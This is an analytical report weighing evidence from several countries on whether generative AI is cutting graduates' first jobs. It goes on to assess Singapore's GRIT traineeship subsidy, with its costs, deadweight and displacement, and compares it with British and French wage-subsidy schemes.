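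The analysis covers Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States. In all four, the graduates' gap has been widening since before the pandemic. The OECD shows this in charts but does not state the size of the gap. It defines young people as those aged 22 to 25. For those without a university degree, the gap has grown recently in Canada and the United States, but not in Australia or the euro area.

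This happened without a deep recession. Unemployment across the OECD was 4.9 per cent in May 2026, though the rate in the median country had risen from 5.4 to 5.7 per cent in a year. The average employment rate rose between early 2024 and early 2026. People aged 55 to 64 accounted for about two-thirds of the increase and those aged 25 to 54 for the rest, while the employment rate of 15- to 24-year-olds fell.

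### Looking for a turning point

The OECD first tested the AI explanation by looking at timing. If language models were the main cause, the gap should have started to widen, or widened faster, when firms began to use them. The OECD dated this using LinkedIn figures on how much faster employers were hiring people with AI skills than people in general. This hiring took off between mid-2023 and early 2024, depending on the country. The graduates' gap was growing well before then, and it shows no turning point around those dates in any of the places studied.

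This is good evidence that AI did not start the trend, but weaker evidence that AI has added nothing to it. Suppose the gap grew by 0.2 points a year before 2023 because firms were moving office work abroad. If that effect then halved and AI made up the difference, the gap would keep growing at the same rate, although AI would be causing half of the new growth. The OECD also averages its figures over four quarters, which blurs sudden changes. A law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions and hires two fewer trainees would not show up in LinkedIn's measure, because it has hired nobody with AI skills.

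The OECD's second test used job adverts from Lightcast, the company that supplied the IMF's data. It compared new adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to language models with those in the least exposed fifth, using the scores of Felten and colleagues. Adverts for the most exposed jobs had fallen behind during the pandemic and again when inflation and interest rates rose. The OECD found no break in this trend at the end of 2023 in the three individual countries or in the median of 15 EU members.

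Unlike the OECD, the IMF's study of Asia found that adverts for more exposed occupations fell behind those for less exposed ones, by nearly 10 per cent in 2024 and 2025. The results may differ partly because the IMF compared occupations within the same country, industry and month, while the OECD compared totals for the two groups. A slump in building work could therefore hide a fall in office vacancies in the OECD's figures.

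The OECD repeated the test for junior posts in the United States and again found no break. This version of the test is the closest to first jobs, but Lightcast labels an advert junior only if it contains words such as "junior" or "entry-level", so it misses many posts for beginners. Adverts are also an imperfect guide to hiring, since some employers advertise posts they do not mean to fill. The American payroll records deserve more weight because they count people actually at work.

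The studies the OECD cites are less reassuring than its own conclusion. Three of them found no significant effect on employment, while six suggest that generative AI has hurt early-career workers in particular. The OECD thinks some of these six results may reflect a weak economy rather than AI, because occupations exposed to AI are common in information, finance and professional services, where firms cut hiring quickly in bad times. That is a fair concern, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed jobs in the United States are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs.

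### Why newcomers suffer first

The OECD's preferred explanation is that new graduates need an employer who is hiring, while people with jobs need only keep them. Graduates who do find work often have fixed-term contracts, which employers end first when business weakens. In the United States, the hiring rate fell from about 4.5 per cent at its 2022 peak to less than 3.5 per cent in 2025. Technology and business services firms were also cutting jobs after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

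The gap was already widening before 2020, so a slowdown that began in 2023 cannot explain it. For the longer trend, the OECD points to three changes. Digital tools have made it easier to give office work to people in other countries, more firms now recruit on demonstrated skills instead of degrees, and older people are staying longer in management jobs, which may leave fewer openings below them. These explanations are plausible, but the OECD doesn't estimate how much of the gap each accounts for.

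The vulnerability of newcomers does not rule out AI as a cause either. The OECD notes that any shock that reduces hiring will hurt young people most, and AI could be such a shock even if it automated senior people's work as much as beginners' work. In August the OECD stated its position more carefully, saying that its evidence "does not show that AI is responsible", which leaves open the possibility that better evidence will show it later.

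### France: fewer hires, similar headcount

Four days before the Bangkok panel, France's central bank published a study with results closer to the American ones. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, compared occupations by their exposure to the technology, meaning how easily it can perform or assist with their tasks. Since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in the exposed occupations. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

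In the French press, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported a drop of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office jobs. The second article added that the jobs easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate. Lambert and Schindler tried to separate these two factors. Because they overlap, neither number can be read as the effect of AI alone.

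Bergeaud and colleagues also compared firms that say they use AI intensively with other firms, and found no significant difference in total employment. Their summary gives no margin of error, so readers can't tell how large a loss the comparison could have missed. One of the two results compares occupations and the other compares firms, and a firm with few AI tools may still be hiring fewer young accountants.

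A firm can hire fewer people without shrinking if fewer people leave. In France, both hiring and departures have fallen. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees. Each year 120 leave and 120 join, and 60 of the recruits are beginners. Then the job market weakens, people become nervous about moving, and only 80 leave, so the firm needs only 80 recruits to stay at 1,000. If it also becomes choosier and only 30 of those recruits are beginners, it has halved the number of first jobs it offers while staying the same size and dismissing nobody.

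AI plays no part in this example. People stay in their jobs in any weak labour market, as Singapore's record-low resignation rate in early 2026 illustrates. Evidence of AI's effect would be a larger fall in hiring in exposed occupations than in others, beyond what any larger fall in departures there could explain. The French researchers found the larger fall in hiring. In their summary, they report that departures also declined, but not whether they declined more in the exposed occupations.

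The evidence is clearer in programming. In March 2026 Insee (2026), the French statistics office, noted that employment in computer programming had begun to fall over the previous two years in both France and the United States, while the value of the industry's output was rising. The decline appeared to affect mostly young entrants. Weak sales can hardly explain it if output is growing, though firms may still be correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic.

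In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concluded that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

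### Canada: a fall in unexposed jobs too

Statistics Canada found that hiring of young Canadians had also declined in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that AI was not the main reason for the fall. MoneySense gave the agency's conclusion in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

A hypothetical example shows why the comparison matters. If youth hiring fell by 20 per cent in exposed jobs and by 17 per cent in the others, most of the decline would need an explanation that applies to both. AI might account for the remaining 3 percentage points. But "little evidence" does not set an upper limit on AI's effect, and an effect of a few points could easily go undetected amid the larger changes in the Canadian economy.

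An earlier study from the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), examined employment instead of hiring. Much as the IMF does, it separated jobs with high exposure to AI and low complementarity from the rest. Employment generally grew in both groups between November 2022 and December 2025. The study describes trends without trying to isolate AI's effect, so it reports no smallest detectable effect. Mehdi and Frenette caution that some of the trends began before chatbots, and that population changes and trade tensions with the United States could explain others.

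Growing employment can coexist with a harder search for work. In a simple model, unemployment settles at the level where as many people find jobs as lose or leave them:

$$u = \frac{s}{s + f}$$

Here *s* is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find work. If *s* is 1 per cent and *f* is 20 per cent, unemployment is 4.8 per cent. If *f* drops to 15 per cent, unemployment rises to 6.3 per cent, even though employers dismiss no more people than before.

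The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in jobs highly exposed to AI has risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people in those fields have become less likely to find work than those in less exposed fields. Workers in the two groups have continued to lose or leave their jobs at about the same rate. This supports the AI explanation better than anything from Statistics Canada, but the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT and does not separate new graduates from other workers.

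Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market since early 2023 is concentrated among teenagers. By mid-2026, more than 20 per cent of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labour force were unemployed. This also counts against AI as the main cause, because teenagers mostly look for work in shops and restaurants, where chatbots can do little of the work. The OECD mentions another factor particular to Canada, a record rise in temporary residents in 2023, which greatly increased the number of young people of working age.

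### Denmark: asking workers whether they use AI

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers, whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. They ran the survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, when it covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. With the help of Statistics Denmark, they linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupations up to December 2024. They published a first version of the paper in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

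Denmark is a good place to look for an early effect because Danes took up chatbots about as quickly as Americans and Danish employers can hire and dismiss people cheaply. About 43 per cent of the workplaces studied encouraged staff to use chatbots. Where employers also provided training and their own chatbot, 93 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 28 per cent used one every day.

The researchers then compared workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that do not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Leaving out the control variables, their model is

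$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau A_i 1\{t=\tau\} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*Y* is the outcome at workplace *i* in month *t*, for example the share of jobs held by early-career workers, and α is the workplace's usual level. *A* is 1 if the workplace encourages chatbot use and 0 if it doesn't. The term in curly brackets picks out one month at a time, so β measures how much more the outcome has changed since November 2022 at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that don't. The controls keep the comparison within the same occupation and month.

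Early-career employment has shrunk in several of the 11 occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing, much as in the United States. But it has not shrunk more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that don't, and total hours, wage bills, hiring and departures have also changed similarly at both. Eighty-five per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may be why employers have not reduced their staff.

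Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out an effect on total hours of more than 2 per cent, but a smaller effect could still include the entire decline in first jobs. Early-career workers make up only about 8 per cent of employment in the data, and their share fell by about 0.6 of a percentage point between October 2022 and December 2024. If the jobs behind that fall had disappeared without replacement, total employment would have been roughly 0.6 per cent lower. Stable total headcount in France or Denmark is therefore very weak evidence about graduates' prospects.

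The estimate for the early-career share itself is more useful, because it rules out effects larger than a third of a percentage point. The share was 8 per cent, so a third of a point is about 4 per cent of early-career jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a fall of about 9 per cent at American firms that adopted AI. A fall of that size would have lowered the Danish share by 0.7 of a point, twice the largest effect the estimate allows.

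Even so, a modest effect remains possible. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated the worst case by assuming that every workplace that encouraged AI use had suffered the largest loss consistent with their data. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.33 gives a decline of 0.14 percentage points in the overall share, compared with an observed fall of 0.6 points. They describe this as "at most a small fraction" of the decline, but it is nearly a quarter.

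The design also cannot detect a change that affects every workplace equally. If the early-career share falls from 8 to 7.4 per cent at both kinds of workplace, β is zero, whatever the reason for the fall. Managers who had never encouraged chatbot use might still have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work soon, and the researchers suggest such hiring freezes as a possible cause. The two groups also differ less than they appear to, because about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to promote them.

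The American firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study had gone further, advertising for people to build AI into their work. A Danish employer who only encourages staff to try ChatGPT has less reason to cancel a graduate post, so both results could be right. The Danish records also end before spring 2025, when Deming thinks coding agents began to matter for junior work.

### What worries the ILO

The ILO's annual youth report, published in August 2026, put global unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds at 12.4 per cent in 2025, or 67 million people, according to Altiorem's *Global employment trends for youth 2026* (2026). The share of young people not in work, education or training was 20 per cent. Between 2023 and 2025, youth unemployment rose in eight of eleven world regions, including North America and most of western Europe.

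Politis' *AI Threatens Entry-Level Jobs as Youth Unemployment Rises* reported that the worldwide youth unemployment rate was 12.3 per cent in 2024 and that the ILO expects it to return to that level in 2026 and 2027. A change of a tenth of a point does not indicate an AI shock. The rate is also a poor guide to graduate unemployment, since many people aged 15 to 24 are too young to have a degree and most people in that age group live in poorer countries.

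The ILO bases its concern about AI mainly on exposure. About 6.1 per cent of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the categories it considers most exposed. The share ranges from 0.9 per cent in low-income countries to 14.3 per cent in high-income ones. Many of these jobs are clerical and administrative, and the ILO sees AI as adding to an existing decline in such work. Technical jobs in science and engineering, which suit many graduates better, have continued to grow in countries at every income level.

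Sukti Dasgupta, who directs the ILO's department for employment, skills and sustainable enterprises, warned that 5.6 million young people could face unemployment, a change of career or withdrawal from the labour market. This figure assumes that 10 per cent of the exposed jobs disappear, a share the ILO did not derive from any observed loss. Exposed jobs make up 6.1 per cent of young people's jobs, so the assumed loss is about 0.6 per cent of all young people's jobs. If 5 per cent of the exposed jobs disappeared, 2.8 million young people would be affected.

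The report's point about "job experience inflation" is more relevant to first jobs. Employers increasingly use experience to filter applicants for entry-level posts, and in AI-exposed occupations more than half of the newly required skills are usually associated with experienced workers. Singapore's vacancies have a similar problem, and in both cases the cause could be a weak job market rather than AI.

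### "In the US and elsewhere"

The best European evidence for Tharman's warning comes from Sweden. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a study in which the weak economy explained most of the overall fall in job adverts. But employment of young people fell in occupations where AI is common, while employment of older workers rose. The university quoted the researchers as saying that the drop in youth employment "seems partly driven by the rise of generative AI".

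An Irish government report similarly found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring and had not displaced many existing staff, according to Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*. The OECD's list of studies that suggest harm to early-career workers also includes one from Britain by Klein Teeselink.

In 2025, 35 per cent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average of 15 per cent. Researchers in Norway compared young people in more and less exposed occupations before and after the tools became widely available. They acknowledged "a slight tendency" in the data, but none of their three methods produced evidence that the young were especially vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). If AI use alone were enough to reduce first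 jobs, the decline should have appeared in Norway earlier than in most countries.

The evidence supports Tharman if he meant that graduates in other rich countries are finding it harder to start work, because the OECD found this in every country it examined. As a claim about AI, "across the board" is too strong. The evidence from Sweden and Ireland fits that claim, and the evidence from France probably does. The evidence from Norway and Canada does not so far, and in Denmark first jobs declined just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did.

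## Paying firms to give graduates a first job

Tharman mainly proposed that governments pay private employers to hire new graduates. This could help whether AI, remote work or a weak economy is keeping graduates out of first jobs. Whether it is worth the money depends on how much a late start harms graduates and how many of the subsidised hires employers would have made anyway. The cause of graduates' difficulty finding work matters more for his second point, that the support should be permanent.

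Singapore has had a small scheme of this kind, GRaduate Industry Traineeships (GRIT), since October 2025. A traineeship is a paid, fixed-term placement that gives a graduate work experience.

### How GRIT works

Trainees spend three to six months with a company or, under the sister programme GRIT@Gov, with a public agency, as Malay Mail (2025) reported before the launch. They receive S$1,800 to S$2,400 a month. The government pays 70 per cent of this and the host the rest, according to Workforce Singapore's *Update on GRaduate Industry Traineeships (GRIT) and GRIT@Gov Programmes* (2026). Citizens and permanent residents can apply if they recently graduated from a university, polytechnic or technical institute, including private and foreign ones.

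There are 800 places, 500 in companies and 300 in public agencies. At the top allowance, the host pays S$720 a month and the government pays S$1,680, or about S$10,000 over six months. Filling every place on those terms would cost the government around S$8 million, which is very little for a national programme.

The Ministry of Manpower's *Combined Oral Answers to PQs on Graduate Employment* (2025) explained that the government kept the scheme small because a large one might crowd out ordinary graduate jobs. The ministry capped the allowance at about half the median starting salary so that trainees would keep looking for full-time work. Placements end after six months to push hosts to decide whether to hire. A host that hires a trainee after at least three months keeps the subsidy for the rest of the placement. Officials check whether the host has recently laid off people doing similar work.

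The cap on trainees' pay encourages them to leave for a proper job, but it also makes them cheaper for firms to use in place of employees. A firm with steady work for ten juniors would pay S$540,000 a year for ten graduates on S$4,500 a month. If it could fill the same jobs with one batch of trainees after another, its share of the allowances would be S$86,400 a year. It would also save on pension contributions, because trainees are not legally employees. The limit on places and the checks on hosts are mainly what prevent this, and both would be harder to maintain in a scheme large enough to affect the whole graduate market.

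### Who took the places

The scheme filled slowly. The figures below come from Workforce Singapore and from three of the Ministry of Manpower's answers to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Trainees taken on so far |
|---|---|
| Early February | close to 350 |
| Late February | close to 400 |
| End of June | more than 550 |
| July | close to 600 |

The first 350 or so were split about equally between companies and public agencies, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on GRIT outcomes* (2026). That means about 58 per cent of the public places had been filled, but only 35 per cent of those with private employers, whom Tharman wants the state to bring in.

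The ministry sees the slow take-up as good news. By February, applications had fallen about 90 per cent from their level at the launch, and many applicants had turned down traineeships because they had found full-time work or "decided to pursue other opportunities". The second reason could include graduates who would rather stay unemployed and keep applying than work for half the usual salary. Some who accepted were unhappy, judging by the South China Morning Post headline *‘Ashamed’: Singapore graduates settle for half pay in brutal jobs market* (2026). The ministry has not published how many applicants declined for each reason.

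### How many trainees found work

By the end of July, 280 trainees had finished. About half had found a job, and about four in ten of those were working for their host, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on GRIT* (2026). So roughly 56, or one in five, stayed with the organisation that trained them. When the member of parliament Andre Low asked how many had full-time permanent jobs, the ministry replied that it had no data separating permanent jobs from other kinds. Nobody can therefore say how often GRIT achieves its stated aim.

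Other counts don't quite match. In August, CNA's *Graduate industry traineeships* (2026) reported that more than 140 people had finished and nearly half had found work. In November, the acting manpower minister, Jasmin Lau, said about 250 had finished and six in ten had found work, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *刘洁敏：人力部考虑推动周期更长“学徒制”培训 以及加强再就业帮助* (2026). The number who have finished cannot have fallen from 280 to 250, so the counts must cover different groups or dates. The employment rate may well have improved, since people who finished in July had a few more months to look for work.

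Even six in ten is hard to judge without knowing how the same people would have done without a traineeship. Tushara (2026) reported in *More S’pore university, polytechnic graduates land jobs by the one-year mark* that, among Singapore's university graduates who were still unemployed after six months, seven in ten had found a job by the one-year mark. This comparison shows no obvious benefit from GRIT, but it is unfair to the scheme for at least two reasons. Many trainees had only just finished, while the other graduates had had six more months to search, and graduates who settle for half pay may have been struggling more to begin with. A fair test would have chosen trainees by lot when applicants outnumbered places, as they probably did at the launch, and, a year later, compared those chosen with the rest.

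More than 95 per cent of trainees said their tasks were relevant, and over eight in ten hosts said they would probably take part in the scheme again. The hosts' answer is weak evidence of success, since most firms would want to take part again when the state pays 70 per cent of the cost.

### The Covid-era traineeships

GRIT is modelled on SGUnited Traineeships, Singapore's pandemic scheme, which ran from June 2020 to March 2022 and had over 12,500 participants, according to Malay Mail. That is more than fifteen times the number of places in GRIT. The ministry reported that close to 90 per cent of participants found regular employment within six months of finishing.

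This looks far better than GRIT's record, but many of the earlier scheme's trainees finished in 2021 and 2022, when the post-pandemic hiring boom helped them find jobs. A placement that keeps someone occupied until a boom arrives will appear to work even if the trainee learns nothing. The ministry warned that GRIT might not match the earlier scheme's results.

Former trainees with degrees started on a median of close to S$3,400 a month, about 8 per cent less than the S$3,700 in the 2020 graduate survey. As the ministry pointed out, the two groups differ, and graduates with the best offers had no reason to become trainees, so the gap doesn't mean that traineeships lowered pay.

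### What a late start costs

Economists have good evidence that graduates who start work in a recession earn less for years. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz followed Canadian men who left university between 1976 and 1995, using records that linked each graduate to his employers. Men who graduated when unemployment was 5 percentage points higher, a rise typical of a severe recession, earned about 9 per cent less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten.

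For a Singapore graduate on S$4,500 a month, a 9 per cent loss is S$4,860 in the first year. If the loss shrinks steadily to zero over ten years, it adds up to about S$24,000, ignoring pay rises and interest. The 9 per cent is an average for everyone who graduated in the bad year, including those who found good jobs immediately, so those who didn't must have lost more.

In *Unlucky Cohorts* (2019), Schwandt and von Wachter studied Americans of all education levels who started work between 1976 and 2015. They also found losses that lasted about ten years, and the least educated were hit hardest. Their follow-up, *Socioeconomic Decline and Death* (2020), found that the damage can return. People who started work during the deep recession of the early 1980s earned less in middle age and died at higher rates than those who started just before or after.

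In Canada, much of the loss came from starting at firms that paid less, rather than from waiting, and graduates caught up by moving to better employers. Those with the most valuable degrees moved quickly, but the earnings of the least advantaged might never fully recover. This suggests that subsidies should go to graduates with the weakest prospects. GRIT does admit people from Singapore's private colleges, fewer than half of whom have full-time permanent jobs six months after leaving. But the ministry chose "leading companies" as hosts, and those firms can pick the applicants who need the least help.

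Tharman stressed a different harm, which is that people lose skills and confidence while they wait. Nunley, Pugh and colleagues (2017) sent fictitious applications to American employers to test how they react to a gap on a graduate's résumé. They found no sign that a spell of unemployment put employers off. But applicants who had taken jobs below their qualifications received 15 to 30 per cent fewer interview requests than those in suitable jobs. The study measured only employers' first response, but it suggests that a graduate may risk more by taking a café job than by searching for a few more months. Governments therefore learn little about the extent of the harm by counting graduates in any kind of work.

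None of these studies covers a lasting fall in demand. They compare cohorts who graduated in a recession with cohorts who graduated in better years, and if employers want fewer beginners every year, there will be no better years to compare with. Canadian graduates recovered because firms started hiring again. In an AI-driven decline, recovery would depend on demand for experienced workers. If that demand holds up, as it has so far in the American payroll records, anyone who gets a year or two of experience should be able to catch up, and the damage would fall mainly on people who never get it. If AI takes over experienced workers' jobs too, the losses could easily last longer than ten years. But students can respond to a lasting change by choosing a different course, which they can't do when a recession arrives in their final year.

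### Hires that would have happened anyway

Employers would have made some subsidised hires without the money, and economists call the share of these hires "deadweight". If a government pays S$10,000 for each of 100 hires and 60 would have happened anyway, it spends S$1 million on 40 extra hires, or S$25,000 each. The average graduate loses S$24,000 by starting in a severe recession, so a subsidy with this much deadweight would roughly pay for itself if it prevented the whole loss.

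Some of the 40 may also have taken jobs that other people would have got, which is called displacement. The other person might be an unsubsidised graduate or an older worker, at the same firm or a competitor. With *S* as the subsidy, *d* as deadweight and *q* as the share of the remaining hires that displace somebody else, the calculation is

$$\text{cost per extra job} = \frac{S}{(1-d)(1-q)}$$

The table applies it to four cases, each with 100 subsidies of S$10,000. The last two use Singapore figures for how many graduates find work without help.

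| Who gets the subsidy | Deadweight | Displacement | Extra jobs | Cost per extra job (S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60% | 0 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Same, with displacement | 60% | 50% | 20 | 50,000 |
| Graduates unemployed after six months | 70% | 0 | 30 | 33,300 |
| All new graduates | 90% | 0 | 10 | 100,000 |

The 70 per cent is the share of unemployed graduates who found a job in the following six months. The 90 per cent comes from Lau, who told Lianhe Zaobao that about 18 in 20 new graduates now receive a job offer within six months, down from 19 in 20. Both rows overstate the waste somewhat, because they don't count the benefit of getting someone into work sooner or into a better job. Still, a subsidy for every new graduate would go mostly to people who didn't need it. Waiting six months before paying cuts the cost by two-thirds, but by then the graduate has already suffered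 some of the harm the subsidy is meant to prevent.

Britain now takes the second approach. The *Government response to the House of Lords Social Mobility Policy Committee report* describes a Youth Jobs Grant, which gives employers a bonus for hiring a young person who has been out of work for six months.

### What happened in Britain and France

Britain had tried a much larger scheme, Kickstart, during the pandemic. It paid the full minimum wage for 25 hours a week, for six months, for people aged 16 to 24 who were claiming benefits and at risk of long-term unemployment. The government planned 250,000 jobs, and about 163,000 young people started one. In *Employment support* (2021), the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, warned that as the economy recovered the state was more likely to be paying for jobs that would have existed anyway. Kickstart and GRIT were both designed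 for a slump, but many of the intended recruits had found work by the time the places were ready.

An earlier British scheme, the Future Jobs Fund, had better results. From 2009 to 2011 it paid employers up to £6,500 for a six-month job, mostly for young people who had been unemployed for a long time, and employers had to show that the job was an extra one. *Impacts and Costs and Benefits of the Future Jobs Fund* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2012) compared participants with similar people who had not taken part. Two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in an unsubsidised job. Dividing £6,500 by 0.11 gives about £59,000 for each additional person in work at that point. Despite this high cost, the department estimated a net gain to society of about £7,750 per participant after also counting the value of what participants produced during the six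 months and their later wages. The comparison couldn't detect whether participants displaced other workers, so the true gain may have been smaller.

The best evidence on displacement comes from a French experiment that Crépon, Duflo and colleagues reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). The participants were young jobseekers who had at least two years of higher education and had been unemployed for at least six months. Private agencies, paid by results, helped them to find and keep a stable job. The researchers randomly set the share of jobseekers offered this help in each of 235 areas, from none to all, and then randomly chose whom to offer it to.

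This design let them compare unassisted jobseekers in areas with and without the programme. Suppose 23 per cent find stable work in areas where nobody gets help, but only 21 per cent do in areas where half of their rivals get it. The programme has then lowered unassisted jobseekers' chances of finding stable work by 2 percentage points, and an ordinary comparison of assisted and unassisted people in the same town would count that drop as a success.

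After eight months, the assisted jobseekers were more likely to have stable jobs. But the advantage soon faded, and part of it came at the expense of jobseekers who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce and where they competed mainly with other educated workers. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

These conditions are uncomfortably close to Singapore's. But the experiment tested help with job search, which does not make hiring cheaper. A wage subsidy gives employers a reason to create posts that would not otherwise exist, so it should cause less displacement. How much less depends on whether firms have useful work for a beginner at the lower cost. If AI software does the same work for almost nothing, even a generous subsidy may create few posts, except at firms that value what a trainee could do later more than this year's output.

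### Temporary and permanent subsidies

The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Integration of GRIT with academic training* (2025) calls GRIT "a temporary programme", as does the education ministry. The government extended it to the 2026 cohort in response to hiring conditions, without committing to later years. Tharman wants governments to make measures of this kind part of their normal policy. GRIT is the kind of tool he proposed, but he thinks the purpose it is used for is out of date.

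Making the subsidy permanent would probably make each extra job more expensive. *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2019) studied a tax break that France gave small firms for new low-paid recruits during the 2008 financial crisis. It raised employment at a reasonable cost. When the economists modelled other versions, they found that it worked because firms had not expected it, it was temporary, and it applied to jobs whose pay could not easily rise. A permanent credit would have cost much more per job. Firms can plan around a permanent subsidy, for instance by turning ordinary starter jobs into subsidised ones, and over time part of the money goes into higher pay instead of more jobs.

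A permanent subsidy can still be justified if firms train too few people even in normal times. A firm that hires a beginner pays for the training, but another firm can recruit the trained worker two years later. Each firm would therefore rather let others do the training, and AI makes this easier because firms no longer need beginners for simpler tasks. Vanessa Tang argues in The Straits Times opinion piece *Apprenticeships, not internships, will boost fresh grad employment* (2026) that AI "cannot eliminate the need for experienced professionals five or ten years from now". If that is right, every firm needs beginners to be trained somewhere, and a subsidy paid by all taxpayers is one way to share the cost. The subsidy's value would lie in the training, so the state should be strict about what trainees learn and less concerned with how many trainees it places.

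### Lim's proposals and the government's reply

Jamus Lim, the opposition economist, wants public money to go mainly towards new hiring instead of retraining. He would turn GRIT into a national scheme covering every sector, with placements of six months to a year. Young people could spend their SkillsFuture credits, a state allowance for training, on a placement. Small firms could claim existing business subsidies for training someone on the job.

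He has a good point about graduates who have never worked, because another course does not give them the two years' experience that an employer is asking for. But his argument about priorities for the whole workforce has weakened since he made it in May, because layoffs have risen. Only 54.9 per cent of laid-off workers now find a new job within six months, compared with 64.6 per cent a decade ago, according to *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts* (Ng, 2026). Many laid-off workers may need to retrain for another industry.

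The government had already turned down a national scheme in March, when Lim first suggested it. Tan See Leng, then the manpower minister, preferred to treat each sector separately and warned that broad wage subsidies could be inefficient and displace older workers, according to The Online Citizen's *Tan See Leng rejects national on-the-job training scheme, backs targeted GRIT approach* (2026). The studies from Britain and France support both concerns, but GRIT's results provide no evidence that a small, targeted scheme does better.

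Lim's party colleague Gerald Giam proposes in *MOM* to skip the traineeship and give a wage credit to firms that hire young people permanently from the first day, with a small retention bonus after a year. He notes that about 53,000 students graduate annually, counting polytechnics and technical institutes, so 800 places can reach very few of them. A permanent job is better for the graduate than six months on half pay. But the more hires the credit covers, the closer it gets to the last row of the table, where nine in ten payments change nothing. Giam suggests a three-year trial with an assessment before any extension, which would show whether that happens.

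### Higher pay and guaranteed jobs

Critics of GRIT often object to the pay. MAJU, a Singapore website, notes that the allowance is about S$2,000 below the median starting salary and comes without pension contributions. It also notes that hosts don't have to offer anyone a permanent job. Lim wants trainees to have the legal status of employees, with paid annual leave.

Employee status would cost hosts little and would remove one of the ways a trainee is cheaper than a junior employee, so it should slightly reduce the temptation to replace junior employees with trainees. Raising the allowance is harder to judge. It would attract more applicants, perhaps including some who would otherwise take a proper job at S$3,000. If hosts still paid only 30 per cent, a trainee on S$3,600 would cost them S$1,080 a month, far less than an employee, while the government's bill would rise by half. Requiring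 hosts to pay a larger share as the placement goes on would be a better way to raise pay, since a firm that won't pay more for a trainee after four months probably won't hire them after six.

A rule that hosts must keep their trainees would also change which trainees they accept. A manager who has to offer a permanent job at the end will take fewer risks and prefer candidates the firm would have hired anyway. The scheme's conversion rate would then look high, mostly because deadweight had gone up. Lim's milder version would make the job depend on reasonable performance and let employers get a waiver if business conditions changed. That leaves hosts some freedom, but officials would have to decide whether a trainee had performed well enough and whether a firm's excuse was genuine.

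### Longer placements

By November the government was moving partway towards Lim's position. Lau told Lianhe Zaobao that three months had proved too short for trainees to learn what firms need or for firms to put much effort into teaching them. Her ministry is considering a longer apprenticeship, and *Acting Manpower Minister Jasmin Lau on supporting fresh graduates and retrenched workers* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that it could take at least 1,000 people from the 2027 cohort, with wage and training support for employers. In September 2025 the ministry had said that GRIT was "not meant to be an employment subsidy".

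The length of a traineeship matters to an employer because the costs come before the gains. Suppose a trainee takes up S$2,000 worth of senior colleagues' time a month for the first three months, then brings in S$1,000 a month more than they cost. The firm is S$6,000 down after three months, S$3,000 down after six, and breaks even after nine. If it keeps the trainee for a year, it comes out S$3,000 ahead, but if it expects to lose them at six months, it will cut back on teaching.

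But a year at GRIT's top rate would cost the government about S$20,000 per trainee, twice as much as six months. With the 60 per cent deadweight from the earlier example, each extra hire would cost about S$50,000. A graduate who might have found a permanent job in the fourth month could also stop looking until the placement ended. Longer placements therefore make most sense for people who have already searched for some time without success, and in occupations that take a year to learn.

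### More work within degrees

Tharman also proposed giving students some of the experience of a first job during their degree. A week after the panel, Singapore announced about 3,000 year-long internships, spread over three years, for students at universities, polytechnics and technical institutes (Koh, 2026, *Year-long internships to be offered to 3,000 tertiary students*). Existing schemes combine study with work in fields such as AI and finance. Lim would add training in communication and judgement in the final year, arguing that AI complements people with those skills.

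Internships let students gain experience before they need a salary, without leaving a gap to explain. In the résumé experiment by Nunley and colleagues, an internship substantially reduced the penalty for graduates who later took jobs below their qualifications. But an internship, like a first job, requires useful tasks for a beginner and a senior colleague with time to teach, so if AI has removed those tasks for graduates, it has removed them for students too.

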